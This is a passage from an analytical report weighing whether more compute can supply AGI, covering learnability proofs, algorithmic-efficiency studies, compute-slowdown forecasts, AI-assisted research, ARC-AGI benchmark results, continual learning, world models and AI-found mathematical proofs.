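The main reply is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). The informal argument is about data from human behavior, but the proof requires a learning method that works on any data a fast program could generate, including data unrelated to people. A method could learn human behavior well but fail on the strange data in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then step 3 would not work.

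Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. The mathematics is not specific to people, so the same steps would "prove" that no computer can learn to recognize the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones.

A general method has to handle every case of a problem, including the hardest, but the cases people want to solve may have structure that makes them easy. In logic, for example, the general satisfiability problem is NP-hard, but a fast method exists when every condition involves only two variables. The formal theory of learning likewise usually requires success on every function in a class and on every distribution of examples, as Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*.

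Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by providing perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that works on every kind of data. That requirement leaves a gap in the proof that ideal conditions don't fill, because human behavior has a great deal of structure. Sentences follow grammar, for example, and chess players make legal moves. Developers also choose networks that suit their data, which is why some designs learn from images so efficiently.

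Guerzhoy considers one possible repair, which is that some human behavior might be impossible to learn from examples because people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including ones designed to produce unpredictable results. But learning may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody should expect a learner to guess it, and failing to guess it is weak evidence about general intelligence.

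Hirahara's paper shows another gap between the proof and real AI systems. In the hard cases, a standard technique called Gaussian elimination quickly finds a simple rule that fits the data, but it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would also work. The simple rule takes about n bits to write down, so in the hard cases the size limit K is smaller than the description of a single situation. Large language models are far larger than their prompts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, while even a very long prompt takes only a few million bits. Other hard cases remain for larger programs if secure encryption is possible, but they also involve data that someone could design to hide a pattern.

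A learner may not need to find every hidden pattern. Fortnow argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that models can handle complex processes by using probabilities. For example, a language model that can't predict exactly what a person will say next can still assign sensible probabilities to different responses.

The formal target also differs from AGI, because Ingenia's program has to match human behavior, and AGI only has to do the work that people do. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose. Developers also train models with rewards for correct answers, and these rewards provide information that samples of human behavior do not contain.

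Guerzhoy's reply is convincing, but it doesn't prove that human-like behavior is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, but they haven't proved it infeasible.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, an NP-hard logic problem in which each condition involves three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives a method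 whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential.

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues does not rely on this hypothesis, but on Hirahara's NP-hardness result and the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast general method, even one that uses random choices. P versus NP is still open and nobody has refuted that assumption, so the formal conclusion, that no polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning for arbitrary data, has the same support as before. A proof that P equals NP would remove that support.

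Losing the hypothesis does weaken claims about how long learning must take, because NP-hardness alone gives no running time. With a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that covers random choices, researchers could have turned the proof into a specific lower bound, with time growing at least as fast as 2 to some power of n. Without it, the proof rules out only polynomial time. Both 2ⁿ and 2^√n eventually grow faster than any polynomial, but for n = 400 the first is about 10¹²⁰ steps and the second is only about a million. Claims that learning needs "astronomical" resources therefore require a separate argument, even for arbitrary data.

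Fortnow notes that hardness results that assumed the hypothesis can no longer rely on it. Hirahara mentions one of them, Rahul Ilango's argument that finding the smallest formula for a given function is hard.

A faster method for 3-SAT does not automatically carry over to every harder problem, so it does not provide a fast way to learn human behavior. It also doesn't affect Guerzhoy's objection that learning from the data people actually produce could be much easier than learning from arbitrary data, even if the latter took exponential time.

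## Whether computing power can supply the missing ideas

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an essay disputing Kurzweil's forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence by about 2045. They objected that Kurzweil's law of exponential growth only summarized past progress and could stop holding at any time. They also argued that running 2011 software on faster machines would not be enough. Smarter software was needed too, and they believed that writing it required a scientific understanding of human thought that researchers had barely begun to acquire. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both sides at length.

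Allen and Greaves expected understanding of the brain to come slowly because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) lists the routes they considered: understanding the brain in detail, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts found the claim hard to assess because Allen and Greaves's essay did not measure how much progress was needed or how fast researchers were making it.

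Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that the essay ignored the arguments of *The Singularity Is Near*. He compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the gas as a whole obeys precise laws. In his view, technology also advances smoothly overall, although single projects are unpredictable. When one approach nears its limit, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, researchers come under pressure to find the next.

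The comparison works fairly well for the price of computing, which depends on many separate improvements. It works less well for missing ideas if only a few of them matter, because chance variations don't average out over a handful of events. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated, since the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information. That limits the length of the design, but even a short design can take a very long time to find.

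Large language models fit neither side's account very well. Developers built them without a theory of human thought, so Allen and Greaves were too strict in requiring one, at least for the abilities models have gained so far. Kurzweil had pointed out that much of AI progressed without insight into the brain, but he expected such insight to speed it up. Allen and Greaves were right that the software had to change, since the models' transformer architecture dates from 2017.

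### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then leveled off, and a simpler method using far more computation outperformed those programs.

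Chess is the best-known case. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Similar success in Go came about 20 years later, once researchers combined search with programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition had already beaten programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

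Sutton's essay recommends two methods, search and learning, which are themselves ideas. It does not say that computation makes ideas unnecessary, so it does not support the strict scaling claim. Sutton also writes that methods relying on hand-built knowledge fell behind when computation became cheap "and a means was found to put it to good use". Even modern image networks still use one human insight about images, convolution, which applies the same small detector across the whole picture. Sutton advises researchers to look for ways a machine can discover things for itself, and to stop programming in what people have already discovered.

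This supports the broad scaling claim more than the strict one. Sutton gives no reason to think that today's method is the last one needed, and no way to predict when the next will arrive. His examples also come from fields where success is easy to measure. A game has a winner and the errors in a transcript can be counted, so a program can learn from millions of attempts. The examples are weaker evidence about work that is hard to score.

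### Where the efficiency gains came from

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much computing power new methods save. An earlier study estimated that language models in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less training compute than those of 2012 for the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the ideas responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

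The researchers took a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most single improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, cut it by a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 they would get by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to about 76 and left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

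Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation by comparing designs at several sizes. Before transformers, the standard design for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. As compute C increased, the transformer's reducible loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−0.067). The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

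The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute. Given the two exponents, it is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in C makes the advantage about 1.9 times larger. Liu and Gore had suggested that the exponents stay the same until someone finds a different kind of system, and the move from LSTMs to transformers looks like an example.

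Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Reduction in compute needed | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

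Because the gains multiply, each change's share of the total is calculated using logarithms. By this measure, the two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88 percent of the total gain. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is still about 6.5 times this total, and better data or many small innovations may explain the difference.

The extrapolation spans a factor of some 60,000 in computing power. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and by the six-FLOP rule its training took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, compared with the much larger 2023 budget. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train transformers well and have published little on scaling LSTMs, which might do better with the same care. The evidence that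 the advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 352.

This history fits poorly with the strict claim, because most of the measured gain came from two changes in method, one of them a new design. But compute could have made up for much of the difference. If developers had kept LSTMs, they could have reached the same loss with 352 times as much compute, which would take about three and a half years to reach at fivefold growth a year. In practice the delay would have been longer, because an LSTM must process a text in order, while a transformer can process all of a training text's tokens at once and so use many more chips in parallel.

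The same results also support the broad claim. The transformer was a modest improvement on a small compute budget, and it became a large one because budgets grew. Compute also helped researchers find the other big change, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to learn how to balance model size with the amount of training text. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may overlook an important idea if they have only enough compute to test it on small models. Automated searches like the one by Xu and colleagues, which chose its candidates by training networks of 20 million weights, would likewise reject a design that does worse than its rivals at that size but improves faster with scale.

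Genewein and colleagues instead attribute algorithmic progress more to many small changes than to a few breakthroughs. If they are right, forecasters can expect fairly steady improvement. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the smooth trend comes largely from growing budgets, which made a few old ideas more valuable every year, and it could flatten unless someone finds another such idea. For example, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers appears to grow by 63 percent a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of two.

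The experiments cover methods up to 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Magic reports matching a recent Chinese model with about 50 times less compute, which suggests that large savings are still available but does not show whether they come from one big idea or many small ones.

### If the growth of compute slows

If new methods depend on compute, a slowdown in compute should also slow the arrival of new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much. Their model has two equations:

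Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for how efficiently the methods of the day use that compute. F is an unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes research. E is the compute a company uses for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β, which is positive, sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

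With a fixed amount of experimental compute, A keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. For A to grow exponentially, E has to grow exponentially as well, and A's growth rate then settles at λ/β times E's. Between 2019 and 2025 both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that Y is proportional to some power of A × C. If γ is that power, and a company's training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

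growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute.

So if compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon's growth rate halves too, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods, so A is fixed and the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. They estimated most of the horizons from other test scores. A single slope for both families, γ, of about 0.45 fitted the 30 data points well. It explained about 91 percent of the variation within each model family and test, and 95 percent after a correction for how each developer had balanced model size and the amount of training text. However, the trend showed signs of leveling off among the largest models,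 and two families provide limited evidence.

That slope gives a rough idea of what larger training runs achieve by themselves. When training compute grows fivefold in a year, the time horizon should grow by 5^0.454, or about 2.1-fold. The older trend, a doubling every seven months, means 3.3-fold growth a year, and METR's latest estimate of 110 days means about tenfold growth. Measured in logarithms, larger runs would explain about three-fifths of the older trend but only a third of the recent one. The rest would have to come from better methods, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which use additional compute.

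Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending for their forecast, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. Under their model, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it reaches that milestone seven years later than the trend would suggest. Delays are longest for distant milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the leveling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are even longer.

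All of this assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit how fast methods improve. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In a version where human labor matters, they found that halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

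The dates already look too late, because METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four since the paper appeared. Under the proportional rule, a company whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would need growth of about fifteenfold a year to produce that change, and Epoch AI's figures for spending at OpenAI and Anthropic show far slower growth. Either developers found gains in reinforcement learning that needed unusually little compute, as Ord suggested, or something other than compute has begun to speed up research. A slowdown in compute would probably still slow progress, but it is doubtful that progress would slow in exact proportion.

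### How long a new paradigm might take

Suppose that AGI does need an idea as important as the transformer. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that even this would be a poor reason to expect a long wait. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. Applied to the wait for the next big idea, it gives the probability that the idea arrives within t years:

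P = t / (t + T)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between one breakthrough and the next. The gap then has a one in four chance of being at least three-quarters over. If it is, and T years have passed since the last breakthrough, at most T/3 years remain. Setting t = T/3 in the formula gives the same answer, 25 percent.

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to 2010. That made it 16 years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an idea as important as deep learning within a little over five years and a 50 percent chance within 16.

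Checking the rule at every moment in past gaps proves nothing. In any completed gap, whether it lasted 2 years or 43, the rule's 50 percent forecast comes true for someone in the second half and fails for someone in the first, so it is always right exactly half the time. A real test has to look at what happened after people had already waited nine years, and Alexander's list of landmarks has very few such cases. Nine years after the multi-layer network of 1967, the rule would have given a 25 percent chance of the next landmark by 1979 and 50 percent by 1985, but the next one on the list is deep learning in 2010. The rule gave a wait that long about a one-in-five chance, so this single case does not refute it.

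The estimate also depends on which ideas count as breakthroughs. If breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate, the two since 1967 that Alexander treats as paradigms (deep learning and the transformer) imply a 10 percent chance of another within three years. The period since 2010 has one new paradigm in 16 years, which implies a 17 percent chance. Adding two other ideas on Alexander's list, training on human feedback in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024, makes three in 16 years and raises the chance to 43 percent. The 25 percent estimate is a reasonable guess within that range, and the historical record is too short to support a more precise one.

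Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems are starting to contribute to the research. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time building up compute, which they now have. Alexander also thinks that if scaling stalled, companies would quickly try the many alternative designs that already exist.

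That last argument fits well with the finding that the value of some ideas becomes clear only at scale. But the rule assumes that one idea will be enough. If AGI needed two independent ideas, each with a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then would be about 6 percent. The rule is still a good answer to anyone who thinks that needing a new paradigm puts AGI safely in the distant future, but it is not evidence that the right paradigm is close.

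### AI systems as researchers

The broad claim would be much stronger if AI systems could do the research themselves, because developers could then buy ideas by buying compute. The best evidence so far comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

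Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but called that number very uncertain. By that estimate, AI help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

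Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The data on unreleased models matter a great deal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the data on public models alone are still consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

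Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight and had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026). Even if the figure were accurate for one kind of work, the gain for the whole company would be smaller. A researcher who spends half the time writing code and becomes 12 times faster at it finishes only about 1.8 times as much work overall. If coding took no time at all, output would only double. Thomas Kwa of METR has modeled this limit, though some colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

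*My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar calculation for an earlier stage and finds that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 percent. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labor, research also needs compute for experiments, and better methods are only part of progress. METR's later estimate is much higher, so either AI systems now help with more than engineering or the earlier calculation was too cautious.

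People still made some of the most important advances. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the jump in ability with Mythos Preview. The company interviewed the people who made the advances behind the jump and concluded that they had done so without significant help from the AI models of the time. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

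Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. There are signs that this is improving. Anthropic compared the next steps that researchers chose in real research sessions with those its models proposed. The best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Choosing the next step within a project is easier than deciding which project is worth starting, so these results are only partial evidence about the kind of judgment that leads to a new paradigm.

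### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI progress could in principle sustain itself if better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but estimates that the effect would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple feedback model, each unit of progress would then lead to only r = 0.1 to 0.2 further units. Total progress would be 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), so the feedback would add between 11 and 25 percent to the original progress and then fade.

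Whitfill and colleagues' equations allow another estimate. In the version that includes labor, suppose that AI systems do all the research and that better methods let the same chips do proportionally more of it. Progress on a fixed stock of chips then speeds up only if α × λ/β is greater than 1, where α is the importance of labor relative to experimental compute. The paper cites estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which give a product of 0.64. This feedback is stronger than in Naam's loop but too weak for progress to keep speeding up on its own. With those numbers, fully automated research would improve methods faster than people do but would slow down if compute stopped growing.

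Both calculations rest on a few years of data, and small changes in the numbers matter. If λ/β were 1.5 instead of 0.95, the product would be just over 1. Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but six weeks later METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic. That finding weakens Naam's case but doesn't refute its main conclusion, because a doubled pace is still very different from a runaway process. METR also examined only one company.

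Genewein and colleagues take a middle position in their Google DeepMind report. A strong feedback loop would make growth faster than exponential, because the growth rate would rise. But real systems usually run into obstacles long before such growth gets out of control, and growth then slows, producing an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows at what point growth would slow in AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

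AI systems have already produced original ideas in mathematics, such as the machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Fortnow described. A computer can check a proof with little computation, so a system can try many approaches and keep the one that works. There is no such checker for a new design for general intelligence, so researchers have to train it and see what it can do, possibly at a scale that only a few companies can afford. They also need to know which abilities to test for. More computing power makes these trials cheaper and lets researchers run more of them, but it does not guarantee that they will try the right design.

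## Abilities that more computing power may not supply

Many researchers who doubt that larger versions of today's AI systems will become AGI point to things that people can do and the systems can't. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several of these abilities, such as learning from little experience, continuing to learn throughout life, and having a working sense of how the physical world behaves. Another common complaint is that AI systems do well on familiar kinds of problems and badly on new ones.

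A developer can raise a system's score without more computing power, by changing the method or training the system on similar problems, so a higher score doesn't prove that computing power closed such a gap. The strict scaling claim requires evidence that abilities improve as the same kind of system grows, preferably on problems its developer couldn't have prepared for.

### Learning from a few examples

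Each training step changes a network's weights only slightly, so learning a new skill usually takes a great many examples. Transformer's article compares Waymo's AI driving system with a teenager in Florida, who needs 50 hours of supervised practice to get a driver's license. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation.

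The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a teenager has already spent years watching things move, with a brain that evolution shaped for the purpose. It may be fairer to ask how quickly an AI system picks up a new task after its main training. LLMs can often learn one from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights.

The best-known tests of this ability are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows two to six pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by moving shapes as if gravity were pulling them. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule.

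*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest solved 24.03 percent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, solved 91.25 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a general model not built for the contest, scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

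A small model can also get good results on these puzzles with little compute. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that solved about 76 percent of the puzzles in the first, easier version. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one H100. At the chip's full speed, that is at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the estimate for Grok 4 is more than 30 million times larger. Cognizant's researchers designed the network around the puzzles, for example by preserving the two-dimensional layout of the grids. The network solved only about 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

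The system Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network and instead searches for short programs that reproduce each puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the contest's 2025 winner, it reached 31.53 percent on the leaderboard.

These small systems work because their designers knew what form the problems would take. A general system has to work without that knowledge, and large models have come closest to doing so thus far. The clearest evidence for the strict claim would be that, among models of the same design, larger ones need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task. The ARC-AGI-2 scores don't show this, because successive commercial models differ in training methods as well as compute.

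### Learning after training ends

A person who starts a new job gets better at it for months or years. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed once the developer releases it, so whatever it learns about a particular job has to fit in its prompt or in notes it can look up. Developers can continue training it on new material, but networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

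Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs have a basic flaw because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. On this view, a larger LLM has the same flaw, and the remedy is a different kind of system that learns from experience as it goes.

The usual reply is that good enough notes can substitute for changing the weights. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, offers some evidence for this because a system has to learn its games while playing them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, evaluates each model in two memory setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, which uses features from the model's developer, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

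ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the standard setup, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to the maximum increased its score from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, its best in that setup. With the developer's memory features, the model scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to none, and its best score was 99.9 percent. On games that it solved in both setups, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the developer's.

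Better memory therefore helped more than extra reasoning and used less compute. This was a modest change of method that needed no new theory of learning. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the first prize for papers in the 2026 contest with a similar idea, according to Faisal. They gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code.

The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, so success at these games is weak evidence about learning over months. The computation needed to use a record also grows quickly with its length, because a standard transformer compares every token with the others.

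Showing that compute had closed this gap would require a model that works at one job for months, improves from its own experience about as fast as a capable new employee, and keeps its other skills. It would also require evidence that models with more compute improve more. The definition of AGI doesn't depend on whether the learning takes place in the weights or in a very good set of notes. The 2026 results make learning through notes more plausible, but they don't establish that it works for months.

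### Unfamiliar problems

Some skeptics suspect that LLMs succeed mainly where a problem resembles something in their training data. Chollet (2026) designed ARC-AGI-3 to avoid such resemblances. Its games use no language, need no outside knowledge and come without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan a series of moves. People could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

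The early failures fit the skeptics' account quite well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded attempts by the two models. Often a model understood what a single move did but misunderstood how the whole game worked. Sometimes it gave up a correct guess or held on to a wrong one.

Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's features |
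|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The 38.3 percent is OpenAI's own figure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move in the foundation's setup. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not software written for the test.

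GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize had asked about 500 members of the public to play and recorded how many moves they needed. With the developer's features, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI systems in this kind of efficiency. Astra wrote itself compact, almost algebraic notes on where objects were and how they affected one another, which is roughly what the earlier models had failed to do.

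Practice may explain part of the rise, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder compares the result with Opus 5's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

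A result from a Tufa Labs team favors scaling. The team won an early ARC-AGI-3 prize with a small open model and very simple supporting software. It told ARC Prize that its gains came from better underlying models and their ability to handle images, and that hand-built tools made the results worse, as one would expect from Sutton's essay.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent in a little over five months, which suggests that today's methods can master a new kind of problem once developers know about it. A generally intelligent system should do well the first time, so the first scores on the next new test will be more informative than the latest scores on this one. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The test's games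 also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real work.

### The physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that predicting text cannot give a machine an adequate understanding of how the world works. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts every pixel of a video wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. A JEPA model first compresses its input into a shorter description that leaves out such details, and makes its predictions about that description.

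If the model also takes account of actions, its prediction has the form

s′ = P(s, a)

where a is an action and s′ is the expected description of the world afterward. A robot can use P to try out many sequences of actions in simulation and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. Transformer reports that a robot using one of Meta's models of this type, V-JEPA 2, moved objects on command that it had never seen before. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the approach to abstract planning, such as breaking the goal of entering a new market into steps.

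This report's definition of AGI covers intellectual work, so a system could meet it without being able to control a robot. LeCun's criticism would still matter if, as advocates of world models suspect, a weak grasp of cause and effect also makes LLMs unreliable at long office tasks.

General models have recently become much better at controlling robots. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model also beat most AI systems built specifically for robots and improved on robot tasks it had never explicitly trained for. Alex Albert of Anthropic commented that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too".

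Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It still failed in one of every 25 attempts at a narrow and repetitive task.

The RoboDojo result is evidence that a language model can learn to deal with physical objects. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 learned to do so through more compute alone, since Anthropic may have changed the training data or methods between the two versions. A better test would hold the methods fixed, add no robot data, and check whether larger models control robots better. Compute would still matter if developers used world models. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build "massive" models that simulate the world.

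### Whether AI systems can have new ideas

If AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, it matters whether AI systems can produce one. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the best evidence so far. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) lists several, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and one that solves a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. Claude also proved Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that some formulas that are easy to define are very hard to compute.

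One of the proofs settles the three-dimensional case of Hugo Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture. It shows that eight smaller copies of a solid with no dents or holes are always enough to cover it. A cube needs all eight, because a smaller copy can't cover two of the original's corners at once. Mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional case by 1955, but the three-dimensional case stayed open for about 70 years. Researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon, which found the proof with very little human help, and a second system translated it into a form that a computer could check.

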